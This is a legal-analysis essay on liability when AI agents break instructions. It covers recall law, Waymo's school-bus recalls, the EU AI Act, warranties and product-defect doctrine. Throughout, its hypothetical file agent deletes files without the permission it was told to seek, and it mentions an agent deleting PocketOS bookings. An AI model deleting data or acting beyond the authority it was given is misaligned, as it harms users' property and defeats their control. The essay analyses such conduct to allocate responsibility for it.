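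The American definition applies less clearly to a single false result. One missed infection does not contradict a claim of 98% sensitivity, but a patient could argue from the words "otherwise perform as intended" that the test was supposed to find this infection. The maker can answer that it intended to sell a test with 98% sensitivity, and the label supports that answer. The answer is much weaker if the label promises detection and gives no figure. Even if the missed infection counts as a malfunction, it is not automatically reportable. One ground for reporting is that a recurrence would have more than a remote chance of causing death or serious injury.

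### Telling a breached rate from bad luck

Trend reporting depends on separating a real increase from chance, and the European Commission's *Manufacturer Trend Report Document* describes the trigger as a "statistically significant increase". The same calculation works for the file agent. Suppose its developer declares a violation rate of 1 in 20,000. In 100,000 runs, the expected number of violations is 5, but the actual number will vary. If the runs are independent, the probability of exactly k violations is close to

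P(k) = e⁻⁵ × 5ᵏ / k!

This is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. Summing its terms gives a 6.8% chance of nine or more violations and a 3.2% chance of ten or more. An investigator who accepts a 5% risk of a false accusation would therefore tolerate up to nine violations and treat ten or more as evidence that the true rate is higher than the declared one.

Such a test misses many real breaches when the batch is small:

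| Runs | Expected violations at the declared rate | Count that suggests a breach | Chance of reaching that count if the true rate is double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 4 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 10 | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 63 | More than 99.9% |

A developer with logs from a million runs will almost certainly notice if its violation rate doubles, but a customer with 20,000 runs usually won't be able to show it. The manufacturer made the declaration and has the most evidence, which is a good reason to give it the duty to monitor, as Article 83 does.

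One violation cannot show a breach by itself, because the declaration allows for some. If the declared rate of 1 in 20,000 is correct and 10,000 customers each make ten runs, about five of them will have an agent that deletes a file, and each could point out that the chance of this was only 1 in 2,000. A complaining customer's past runs are a biased sample, because customers complain after a violation. Runs counted from the complaint onwards don't have this bias. If the next 2,000 contained two more violations, the customer would have a strong case, since the chance of two or more at the declared rate is below 0.5%.

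The calculation also assumes that violations are independent. If they cluster in a few customers' set-ups, the developer's average could be accurate even though one customer's agent deletes files far more often. Whether that breaches the developer's declaration depends on whether the declared figure applies to each set-up or to all of them together.

### The Wheels case

American law on vehicle recalls also treats the number of failures as evidence of a defect, even if the manufacturer never declared a rate. The leading decision is the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), which lawyers call the Wheels case. The court had to decide what counted as a defect "in performance" under a 1966 statute that required carmakers to notify owners of safety defects.

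General Motors (GM) fitted about 810,000 three-piece wheels, made by Kelsey-Hayes, to some 200,000 pickup trucks from the 1960 to 1965 model years. Some of the wheels broke suddenly on the road. In 1968 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader reported an accident that had injured someone, and the government began an investigation. GM had records of 53 failures. The government later collected sworn statements from 160 owners, who reported 436 failures, or roughly 1 wheel in 1,860. Its statistician estimated that it could have documented 1,503, or roughly 1 in 540, by contacting every owner known to have reported a failure.

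GM blamed the owners, many of whom had put heavy camper bodies on their trucks. It argued that only failures within the loads in the owner's manual could show a defect. The trial court had held that a large number of failures was a defect whatever the cause. The appeal court rejected both positions and ruled that a part has a defect if it breaks a "significant" number of times in normal operation. Normal operation includes the use that the manufacturer specified and any abuse it could reasonably foresee, but failures from ordinary ageing and wear don't count.

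The government doesn't have to explain why the parts broke. If it shows a significant number of failures in a part meant to last as long as the truck, courts presume that the failures happened in normal operation, and the manufacturer has to prove that unforeseeable abuse caused them. The judges reasoned that Congress wanted to protect people as they really drive, including careless owners. GM's own statements supported this reasoning. One of its lawyers had told officials that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". Each truck also carried a plate giving a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds, although trucks with these wheels could safely weigh only 5,500 to 6,700 pounds, depending on the tyres.

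The court still sent the case back for trial, without deciding whether the wheels were defective. Some of the government's own witnesses had described very heavy loads, including one totaling 9,700 pounds, and the court held that GM was entitled to argue that nobody could have foreseen them.

The court set no threshold for a "significant" number. The number must be more than trivial, and normally it won't be a large percentage of the parts made. Whether it is significant depends on the component's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable components and the component's importance to safety. In another recall case, *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the federal trial court in Washington restated the rule that more than a trivial number of defect-related failures raises a presumption that the whole class of vehicles is defective. The manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption.

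This approach suits software whose failures nobody can explain. A court applying it to the file agent would not need to know whether sampling or an odd folder name caused the deletions. The court in the Wheels case counted failures per product, which would make the agent's rate look worse than it does per run. The 9.5% chance that a customer will lose a file in 2,000 runs is many times the share of wheels that broke. But the court's factors include the importance of the component, and a broken wheel can kill people, while the agent might delete a duplicate that nobody misses. The court also stressed that the recall statute is preventive, and that the law on compensation does not control what counts as a defect under it. A finding that a product needs a recall therefore does not settle whether an injured person can recover damages.

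### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Recall law has since reached driving behaviour that depends on machine learning. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into the robotaxi company Waymo on 17 October 2025. It acted on one media report that a driverless car in Atlanta had stopped for a school bus and then driven around it while children were getting off. NHTSA treated this single incident as a reason to look for a rate. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) explains that there had probably been other such incidents, because Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week.

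Waymo recalled the software in December. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release from August had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and made the car drive on to get out of the way. Waymo's engineers found the cause while analysing an increase in such incidents, and the company installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations for the behaviour, but no collisions.

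Waymo reported on the form that 100% of the 3,067 recalled products had the defect. Most of those cars had presumably never driven past a stopped school bus, so the answer makes sense only if the defect is the software's tendency to do that, which every copy shared. By the same reasoning, either every copy of the file agent has the defect or none does, and any defect exists before a deletion reveals it.

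Nobody had declared an acceptable rate for illegally passing school buses, and the actual rate is hard to calculate. The fleet drove two million miles a week and received about one citation per 1.2 million miles over the seven weeks in which the citations occurred. But a car can only make this mistake when it meets a stopped school bus, so the useful figure is the share of those encounters in which the car passed illegally, and Waymo's recall report does not include it. Before deciding on the recall, the company's safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Whatever the comparison showed, the board did not consider it a reason to leave the behaviour uncorrected.

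Incidents continued after the correction. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and checked with a remote human assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus. The car checked with a person first, as the file agent is supposed to do, but the system still failed because the person gave the wrong answer.

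In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry to determine whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools had documented six. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of the period, and citations include only recorded violations.

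The January incident had a different cause from the one that Waymo corrected. Any recall of behaviour faces this difficulty, because correcting one reason for passing a stopped school bus may leave others in place, whereas replacing a cracked wheel removes the crack. NHTSA can either treat each cause as a separate defect or treat passing stopped school buses as one defect that Waymo has not finished fixing. The second view puts more pressure on the company and is closer to the Wheels case, in which the government could prove a defect without identifying its cause.

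Waymo has also recalled cars that slowed for a flooded lane on a fast road but might not stop, as described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Another NHTSA recall notice covers cars that could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a correction for that problem.

### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

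Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

The Act also imposes a duty to report serious incidents. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act does not define malfunctioning. In September 2025 the European Commission released draft guidance on these reports for consultation, but guidance of this kind does not bind the courts.

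The Act's definition covers incidents as well as malfunctions, so a harmful error can be reportable even if the system performed as declared. If it covered only malfunctions, a provider could argue that an error within its declared accuracy needed no report. The Act also has no counterpart to the exemption for expected erroneous results in diagnostic tests, so declaring an error rate does not remove the duty to report the serious harm that results. That seems right for reporting, which is meant to let authorities learn about harm, but it does not make every reportable output a defect.

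The duty to declare accuracy is not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, that took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

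The file agent would probably not count as high-risk, because managing a company's documents is not in itself a listed use. Its developer would then have no duty under Article 15 to declare a violation rate, and a customer who wanted the figure would have to ask for it in the contract.

### Who sets the rate, and for which acts

If developers choose their own error rates, they have a reason to choose high ones. A developer that declares one unauthorised deletion in 100 runs will almost never breach its declaration, while a competitor that declares one in 20,000 runs a real risk of doing so. Buyers can push for lower rates, but only if they can compare the figures, and developers currently measure different behaviour under different conditions. The law on diagnostic tests deals with this problem partly by requiring a test's benefits to outweigh its errors. The AI Act requires an "appropriate"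 level of accuracy, which leaves authorities and courts to decide what that means. In the Wheels case, the comparison with similar components gave the court an outside standard, and regulators could use the same method for agents once enough developers publish comparable rates.

The conditions of use matter as much as the error rate. A developer might measure the file agent's rate on tidy folders with clear instructions, while customers give it vague requests and more access than it needs. Applied here, GM's argument about the loads in the manual would mean that violations in messy set-ups don't count. The court would answer that a manufacturer has to allow for the carelessness it can foresee. Leaving a powerful access token in a file, as PocketOS did, is a common enough mistake that a developer could hardly call it unforeseeable.

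A developer can reasonably reply that it cannot test every configuration. The court in the Wheels case made some allowance for this. A component might be defective in police cars but not in family cars, because police drive differently, so the court allowed manufacturers to show that failures were limited to one distinct type of use. A developer could likewise declare separate rates for separate uses, or exclude some uses. But customers have to be able to find the exclusion. GM's load limits for these wheels were in a table about tyre inflation, and an owner who looked up vehicle weights in the manual would have found no entry.

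A more basic objection is that some acts should have no permitted rate. Few people would accept a declaration that a car will drive past one stopped school bus in 20,000, even if human drivers do worse. An engineer would answer that every system has some rate, and that refusing to write it down only hides it. Both points have force, and the 2013 guidelines on medical devices offer a workable compromise. If a test's errors could kill, every false result counted as an event, even if the maker had predicted it, but the test could stay on the market.

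The guidelines applied similar reasoning to very small risks, using the example of a pacemaker manufacturer that found a software bug and calculated that the chance of serious harm was negligible. The manufacturer did not have to report the bug as long as no patient had suffered. If a patient had died or suffered serious harm, it would have had to report the case and reassess the risk, however small its original estimate. A developer of the file agent could similarly accept a declared rate of deletions that the user can undo, but investigate every permanent deletion. A single permanent deletion would not prove that the declared rate was wrong, but the developer would have to find out whether it was.

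## Warranty and what the supplier promised

A company that loses files to an AI agent will usually have to base its claim on a contract. In the United States, this is mainly because of the economic loss rule, which generally stops buyers from using tort law (the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence) to recover purely financial losses when a product doesn't work as expected. The Supreme Court gave the standard explanation in East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval (1986), a dispute over ship turbines that had damaged only themselves. The Court reasoned that contract law should cover such failures, since a buyer can negotiate a warranty or pay less without one.

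The rule does not cover damage to "other property", meaning property apart from the product itself. Files that an agent deletes seem to qualify, because the customer owned them before using the agent. But courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose, and some apply the rule even to other property if the parties could have foreseen the damage when they made the contract. A customer who bought software to manage files would have difficulty arguing that damage to those files was unforeseeable.

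The rule is hardest on people who have no contract with the model's supplier. The car rental businesses that relied on PocketOS, for example, had bought nothing from the developer of the model that deleted their bookings.

### Express and implied warranties

American warranty law for goods comes from Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that nearly every state has enacted. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-313*, a seller can give an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods, describing them, or showing a sample. The statement or sample must be "part of the basis of the bargain", which roughly means it helped define what the buyer was paying for.

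A seller can give a warranty without using the word "warrant" or intending to give one. But under Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-313*, mere opinion or praise does not create a warranty. A vendor that calls its agent "the most dependable on the market" has probably promised nothing. But if the vendor writes that "the agent asks before every deletion", a single unapproved deletion breaks the promise, however rare such deletions are.

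Someone who buys grain after inspecting a handful can expect the rest to match it. Suppose a salesperson demonstrates a stochastic agent by asking it to tidy 20 folders, and it asks permission every time. An agent that failed to ask in one run out of ten would still pass this demonstration 12% of the time, so the buyer has learned little about the violation rate. Even so, the demonstration may be a legal promise that the product will behave the same way after the sale, so a careful vendor would state the violation rate during the demonstration.

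The UCC also implies warranties that the seller never stated. Under section 2-314, a merchant's goods must be merchantable, which means, among other things, that they are fit for their ordinary purposes and would pass without objection in the trade. Under section 2-315, goods must be fit for the buyer's particular purpose if the seller has reason to know that purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill to choose something suitable.

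The violation rate matters much more to these implied warranties than to a promise containing the word "every". If comparable agents delete something without asking in 1 run in 5,000, the file agent, at 1 in 20,000, is better than the trade standard and probably merchantable. But the same rate could make it unfit for a particular purpose if, for example, a law firm tells the vendor that it needs an agent to organise the only copies of its clients' evidence, and the vendor recommends the file agent.

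All this assumes that the agent is "goods". American courts have often applied Article 2 to packaged software, but a customer who reaches a model over the internet never receives a copy, so the arrangement looks more like a service. A service supplier usually owes reasonable care and does not give a guarantee of results unless the contract includes one. English law has a similar division. SCL's *Warranties, Limitation and Exclusion Clauses Revisited* explains that software on physical media generally counts as goods, which brings an implied term of satisfactory quality.

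### "As is" and "materially as documented"

Sellers can exclude the implied warranties by using the right words. Under the usual rules, set out in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *336.2-316 Exclusion or Modification of Warranties*, a disclaimer of merchantability must mention merchantability and, if written, must be conspicuous. A disclaimer of fitness must be written and conspicuous. This is why so many software terms have a paragraph in capital letters. "As is" and "with all faults" work without naming merchantability, although the law guide *Sales and Leases* notes an exception when the circumstances indicate otherwise, perhaps because the seller made a fraudulent misrepresentation.

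An express warranty is harder to disclaim. The drafters' official notes, reproduced in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, explain that express warranties rest on the "dickered" (haggled-over) parts of a deal, so a form disclaimer contradicts what the parties agreed. The comments on disclaimers add that a clause excluding "all warranties, express or implied" has no effect where it conflicts with an express warranty. If a vendor advertises that its agent asks before every deletion, it therefore can't cancel that promise with a disclaimer in the contract.

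Under the US federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, a company that gives a written warranty on a consumer product can't disclaim the implied warranties altogether. The Act covers tangible personal property, according to Terms.Law's *The Legal Limits of Disclaiming Warranties* (2025), so it would be difficult to apply to an online agent.

Companies that sell software to businesses usually disclaim the implied warranties and offer a narrow express one. In a sample clause from Vaquill's *Warranty disclaimer*, the seller promises that "the Services will perform materially as documented for 90 days". The documentation then works much like an engineer's specification, except that the seller writes it and can leave things out. The customer has something to enforce if the file agent's manual describes a setting that makes the agent ask before deleting, but very little if the manual says only that the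 agent "helps manage documents".

A customer could argue that a developer's published rules for model behaviour also count as documentation, because they describe how the product behaves and the developer published them for people to read. The developer would reply that the rules describe its aims in training. That reply is convincing if the document is written as a set of aims, but less so if the sales material cites it as a reason to trust the product.

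The parties would argue about whether the agent, given its violation rate, "materially" does what the manual describes. The vendor could point out that it does so in 99.995% of runs. The customer could answer that losing a database is material however many other runs went well. The customer's argument seems better for a permission setting, which exists to prevent rare disasters.

The 90-day limit also favours the vendor. A company that makes 2,000 runs a year makes about 490 in the first 90 days, and has a 2.4% chance of seeing the file agent break its instruction in that time. The agent had the tendency to delete from the first day, but the customer's 90 days to report a problem will usually end before the customer knows of one.

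### Ordinary bugs in court

In Saphena Computing v. Allied Collection Agencies (1989), a supplier had written programs for a debt collection agency, and the programs still had faults when the two companies agreed to part. The English Court of Appeal held that the programs had to be reasonably fit for their purpose, but that delivering defective software was not necessarily a breach. Software often needs testing and modification after delivery, and the supplier was entitled to a reasonable time to do that work. The customer had ended the process early, so it could not claim for the remaining faults.

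A few years later, in St Albans City and District Council v. International Computers Limited (1996), the supplier, ICL, tried to use the same reasoning. ICL had supplied a system for administering the community charge, a local tax on adults. An error in the software overstated the local population by nearly 3,000, and the council relied on that figure and set its tax too low. ICL argued that the council knew the system was still in development. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because knowing that did not mean the council had agreed to accept software that could not do what was expected of it at that stage. The council needed a correct population count when it set the tax, so a later correction was no use to it.

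ICL's standard terms limited its liability to £100,000, but the trial judge found the limit unreasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 and awarded about £1.3 million. The judge took into account that ICL was a large company with £50 million of insurance cover. The Court of Appeal agreed that the limit was unreasonable but reduced the award because the council had recovered part of the shortfall from taxpayers the following year.

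The American customer in M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software (2000) did much worse. Mortenson, a construction company, used Timberline's program to prepare a bid for work at a hospital. It won the contract, then found its bid was about $1.95 million too low, which it blamed on a bug. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a newer version to some other customers. But the software's licence limited Mortenson's recovery to the fee it had paid. Mortenson said it had never seen the licence, but the Washington Supreme Court held that Mortenson had accepted the terms by installing and using the program. The limit decided the case, so the court didn't have to say whether the bug breached a warranty.

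Saphena offers limited help to a vendor of AI agents, because the court could tolerate the faults only on the basis that the supplier was going to find and remove them. If the file agent's deletions come from sampling, they will continue at about the same rate for as long as the customer uses that version, and there may be no fault for a programmer to find and remove. The vendor would do better to argue that an agent with a low violation rate is already reasonably fit. A judge following St Albans would then ask what the customer needed the agent to do at the time, and a customer who had asked for a reliable permission step needed one from the start.

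### Defects the supplier knew about

Timberline's knowledge of the bug made no difference to the outcome, which troubled some American scholars. The American Law Institute (ALI), a body of judges, lawyers and academics that drafts model rules, later proposed a warranty that suppliers could not exclude. Anyone who is paid for software would warrant that it has no "material hidden defects" that they knew about when they supplied it, according to CIO's *New software contract principles prompt worries*. The warranty is part of the *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, which ALI's members approved in May 2009, as the lead drafter of the Principles recounts in *Contract Law in Context* (Hillman, 2010). The Principles are not law and bind nobody unless a court adopts them.

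CIO reported that the industry feared such a rule would expose it to crushing claims, because all software has bugs. CBS News published the objections of a lawyer named Radcliffe, who complained that nobody knew what "material" and "hidden" would mean. The drafters replied that the rule only applied existing law to software, namely some duties to disclose and the law against fraudulent concealment. The rule also doesn't cover bugs the supplier never knew about, which removes much of the risk the industry described.

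Radcliffe's question about "hidden" is a good one for language models because their developers now publish some of their failure rates. A defect is most naturally considered hidden if the supplier didn't disclose it and the buyer could not reasonably have found it. A short trial is unlikely to reveal the file agent's deletions, so whether they are hidden depends on whether the vendor disclosed them. If the vendor tells customers that the agent deletes something without asking in about 1 run in 20,000, the defect is no longer hidden, and a customer who goes ahead has accepted it, as a person does when buying a cheap car with a known fault.

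It is much less clear that a figure in a long safety report has the same effect. The report might cover only the model, while the customer is buying an agent from a different company, and the test behind the figure might have nothing to do with deleting files. A customer is unlikely to connect the figure to the agent without help.

A published average can also conceal a defect if the deletions cluster in one kind of set-up and the developer knows this from its logs. A customer with that set-up who reads "1 in 20,000" doesn't know that their own risk is higher. On a fair reading of ALI's rule, the developer would have hidden the defect even though it disclosed the average. The rule would give developers a reason to publish rates for each kind of use, but it could also discourage them from studying their logs, because it applies only to what they know.

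### Consumers in the European Union

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) is enacted law that protects European consumers. It applies when a business supplies digital content or a digital service to someone acting outside their trade or profession, whether the consumer pays money or, in most cases, provides personal data instead. It does not cover the file agent's work for a company, but it would cover a similar agent that someone buys to sort family photographs.

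The service must meet two sets of requirements. The subjective requirements in Article 7 come from the contract and include the service's description, functionality and quality. The service must also suit any particular purpose that the consumer made known by the time the contract was concluded and that the trader accepted. The objective requirements in Article 8 apply whatever the contract contains. The service must be fit for the normal purposes of its type and have the qualities and performance that are normal for that type and that a consumer may reasonably expect. Advertising counts towards that expectation, and the service must also match any trial version. According to recital 45, the objective requirements are needed because a trader could otherwise deprive consumers of their rights by writing a contract with very low standards.

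Article 8(5) allows a trader to supply something below the objective standard only if the trader specifically informed the consumer, when they made the contract, that a particular characteristic deviated from that standard, and the consumer "expressly and separately accepted that deviation".

Many AI products show a line like "AI can make mistakes" near the box where the user types. This line fails almost every part of the test for a waiver under Article 8(5). It does not identify a particular characteristic or state that anything falls below a normal standard, and it usually appears after the consumer has signed up. The consumer also never accepts it separately, and ticking a general box for the terms and conditions would not count as separate acceptance. A notice would have a better chance if it appeared at sign-up with its own tick-box and read something like: "This agent is supposed to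 ask before it deletes files. In about 1 run in 20,000 it deletes without asking. I accept this."

A trader has a better argument that avoids Article 8(5). If every agent of this type sometimes breaks instructions, occasional violations are normal for the type, so there is no deviation for the consumer to accept. The familiar notice supports this argument because it helps to show what a consumer can reasonably expect. The argument has force for wrong answers to factual questions, which most chatbot users have come across, but it is weaker for a permission setting. A consumer who switches on "ask before deleting" is using a control meant to protect them from the agent's mistakes, and few people would expect that control to fail in the same way. If competing products block unapproved deletions with ordinary code, failure isn't normal for the type either.

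A valid waiver under Article 8(5) excuses only a departure from the objective requirements. If the contract promises that the agent will ask every time, the consumer can still rely on Article 7.

The directive also makes proof easier for the consumer. For a service supplied continuously, the trader has to prove that it conformed during the contract, and the consumer only has to cooperate, within reason, in finding out whether their own equipment caused the problem. This matters when the consumer can't reproduce a model's misbehaviour, since the trader is more likely to have the logs. The remedies are limited to having the service brought into conformity, paying a reduced price or, in more serious cases, ending the contract. Compensation for the lost photographs depends on national law, which the directive doesn't change.

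### Who pays for an agent's mistakes

The terms of AI services have generally put this loss on the user. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for instance, supplied the service "as is" and capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or the user's payments over the previous twelve months. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, however large the loss.

Banks took a similar position in late 2026, when personal agents began requesting access to customers' accounts. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced in October that the bank was blocking outside agents from customer accounts, as Hong reported in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026). The bank's website *Terms of use* also cover agents that get through. They make someone who uses an agent responsible for errors it makes by misreading their instructions, and "if it performs unintended actions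 or exceeds the authority you gave it". This describes an instruction violation almost exactly, and the terms make the customer responsible for it however often it happens.

The same terms require agents to label their traffic "clearly and deterministically", and make the user responsible for ensuring that they do. A user can't guarantee that by instructing a stochastic model, but the agent's maker could, with ordinary code that adds the label to every request.

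Other banks went further. According to Colliander's *Bankerna* (2026), Wells Fargo's terms of 24 November treat an agent's instructions as though the customer had given and approved them. The customer must withdraw the agent's authority in time and keep evidence of doing so, and remains responsible until the bank has been told. Colliander reports that Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if the customer can prove that they ordered the agent to stop and it carried on. Under Citi's terms, the customer bears the loss even if someone hacks the agent, but these terms do not apply to the bank's own agents.

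These terms apply only as far as the law allows. A federal rule, Regulation E, limits what American consumers can lose through unauthorised electronic transfers, typically to $50 for a stolen card if they report it within two business days. But a transfer by someone the customer gave access to doesn't count as unauthorised until the customer has told the bank to stop honouring that person's transfers. Colliander notes that no court or regulator has decided whether an AI agent is "someone" in this sense. California has begun to examine whether the banks are shifting losses unfairly, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

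A bank can fairly argue that it didn't choose the agent and can't inspect it. The bank's terms apply only between the bank and the customer, who could still claim against the agent's vendor. But the vendor's terms may provide the agent "as is" and cap the vendor's liability. The customer then bears nearly all of the loss, despite knowing less about the violation rate than the vendor and having less control over it than either company.

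### Whether a prompt can be part of the specification

The promises discussed so far come from the supplier, but the instructions an agent breaks usually come from the customer, often long after the contract began. It isn't obvious that breaking one puts the supplier in breach.

The traditional rules weigh against treating a customer's prompt as part of a warranty. An express warranty must come from the seller, but the buyer writes the prompt. The warranty of fitness depends on what the seller had reason to know when the parties made the contract, and Article 7 of the EU directive has a similar time limit and also requires the trader's acceptance. Normally, nobody at the developer reads the prompt or agrees to it. The rules also make practical sense, because if a prompt could add terms to a contract, someone paying $20 a month could get a guarantee that no accountant would give by typing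 "never make an error in my tax return".

An agent's reply to a user is a weak basis for a warranty. If a user tells an agent never to delete anything without asking, it will probably reply that it understands and will always ask first. If such replies were warranties, anyone could get any warranty by asking for it. Courts do sometimes hold a company to what its software tells customers. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. But that claim was for negligent misrepresentation, and the passenger had bought tickets in reliance on the answer, whereas a user who signed up months before the agent's reply hasn't bought anything in reliance on it.

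A better argument for the customer starts with what the supplier promised. A courier company promises to deliver parcels to the address on the label. The sender writes the address after agreeing to the company's terms, and nobody negotiates over it, but delivery to a different address is still a breach. The label specifies what the existing promise requires for that parcel, without adding a new term to the contract. If an agent's documentation says that users can restrict its actions with written instructions, a prompt can likewise specify what the supplier's promise requires for a particular run.

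This argument works only if the supplier has made a promise whose details the prompt can fill in. That promise covers only the kinds of instruction that the documentation describes, so it still doesn't include the tax guarantee. A supplier can also qualify the promise by writing that the agent "usually" follows instructions, or does so in 99.99% of runs. The documentation then determines how often the agent must do what the prompt says. This seems right in business contracts, because both sides can see the figure and set a price accordingly.

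### The file agent's contract

The legal effect of the instruction in the file agent's configuration never to delete without asking depends on who wrote it and what the supplier promised. If the supplier wrote it and advertised the agent as one that always asks, the advertisement is an express warranty and the configuration is evidence of what the supplier meant. If the supplier wrote it but told nobody, it was probably never part of the bargain. If the customer wrote it after buying a general-purpose agent, it is a prompt, and matters only if the supplier promised that the agent would follow prompts.

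| What the supplier promised | Does one unapproved deletion breach it? | The customer's main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never deletes without asking | Yes | A cap on liability, or a clause excluding indirect losses |
| No more than 1 unapproved deletion per 20,000 runs | Not by itself | Proving that the true rate is higher |
| It performs materially as documented, and the manual describes a permission setting | Probably, if the loss is serious | A short warranty period, with repair or a refund as the only remedy |
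| Nothing, because the vendor sold it "as is" | No | Showing that the vendor concealed something or broke another legal duty |
| Nothing specific, but the buyer is an EU consumer who accepted no deviation | Probably, if comparable agents have reliable permission settings | Compensation depends on national law |

The same deletion at the same rate can therefore breach one contract and be allowed under another. Some lawyers would see nothing wrong with that, since contracts let people buy different levels of reliability at different prices. That is reasonable when the buyer is a large company that can ask for the violation rate and negotiate it. A small business that clicks "accept" can't do either, and the only figure in its contract may be the cap on the supplier's liability.

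A customer with bargaining power would do well to ask the vendor to put a permission check between the model and the files, and to warrant that no delete command will reach the files without the user's approval. The vendor can test that code in the ordinary way. No developer can honestly guarantee that a model will always follow an instruction, and one that promises it anyway is betting that few customers will claim. With the check in place, the customer no longer needs to know how often the model fails to follow an instruction.

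## Manufacturing defects as departures from the intended design

A customer whose contract contains no useful promise may still have a claim in tort. Under American product liability law, a business that sells a defective product is strictly liable for the injury and property damage the defect causes. The injured person doesn't need a contract with the seller or proof that anyone was careless, but must show that the product was defective.

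The most influential definitions of a defect come from the American Law Institute's Restatements, which summarise judge-made law. Courts can ignore a Restatement, but many adopt its wording. The institute approved the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability in May 1997, according to *Restatement Third, Torts* (Henderson, 1997), which one of the Restatement's drafters introduced. The Restatement recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings.

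Section 2(a) covers manufacturing defects. Porter (2026), in *Coates v. Ford Motor Company*, quotes the rule that a product has such a defect when it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised" in preparing and marketing it. The defect must exist when the seller sells or distributes the product.

### An exploding bottle

Suppose a drinks company's drawings call for bottles with walls 4 millimetres thick. One bottle leaves the factory with a thin patch and bursts in a waiter's hand. The waiter can prove a defect by comparing the bottle with the drawings, or with other bottles from the same line. Under section 2(a), the bottle is defective even if the company bought the best machines and inspected every bottle. If the drawings had called for thin walls, every bottle would match them, and the waiter would have to challenge the design, usually by showing that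 a reasonable alternative would have been safer.

A manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by defective units even if it expected some units to be defective. Turner and Richardson (1999), in *Software Defect Classes and No-fault Liability*, point out that manufacturers know some units will be imperfect however careful their quality control is. If 1 bottle in 20,000 has a thin patch, a company that sells a million bottles knows that about 50 of them are dangerous, and it is liable for the injuries they cause. A declared error rate can excuse the maker of a diagnostic test when the test gives a wrong result, but it wouldn't excuse the bottler from compensating the injured waiter. The file agent fails at the same rate as the bottles, so its developer's liability may depend on whether a wrong deletion counts as the same kind of defect as a thin patch.

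### Inferring a defect from an accident

The broken product is often thrown away before an expert can examine it, so Section 3 of the Restatement lets a court infer a defect without proof of what the defect was. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and it must not have resulted solely from other causes, such as misuse or a bad repair. Lawyers call this the malfunction theory. It grew out of a similar rule in negligence law, which dates from an 1863 English case about a barrel of flour that fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by.

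Millentine Coates tried to use the malfunction theory against Ford. She was driving a 2002 Ford Explorer in the US Virgin Islands in 2016 when, by her account, the airbags inflated for no reason and she crashed into a hillside. Porter, writing for a federal appeals court, accepted that this was some evidence of a defect. But the airbags' control module had survived the crash, and nobody had taken it apart, although Coates's expert had suggested doing so. The court held that the theory is unavailable when the plaintiff can inspect the product. It added that Coates would have lost anyway, because a 14-year-old car with three owners and several accidents could easily have developed the fault after Ford sold it.

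Courts elsewhere disagree about whether the product must be lost or destroyed, and some don't accept section 3 as written. Hecht wrote in *Ford Motor Company v. Jack Ridgway and Linda Ridgway* that section 3 does not accurately restate Texas law.

The theory would help the file agent's customer. Unless the developer has updated the model, the tendency to delete was there from the first day, so the customer wouldn't have the problem Coates had with the age of her car. The customer also wouldn't have to choose at the start between a manufacturing and a design defect, since Coates relied on both. But the developer could argue that the model still exists and can be inspected. The customer would reply that only the developer has the weights, and that the weights alone won't explain why one run went wrong. Coates made a similar argument about crash data that the module had failed to record, and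 the court rejected it because she hadn't examined other evidence. The customer would therefore be wise to demand the logs and a replay of the run before relying on section 3.

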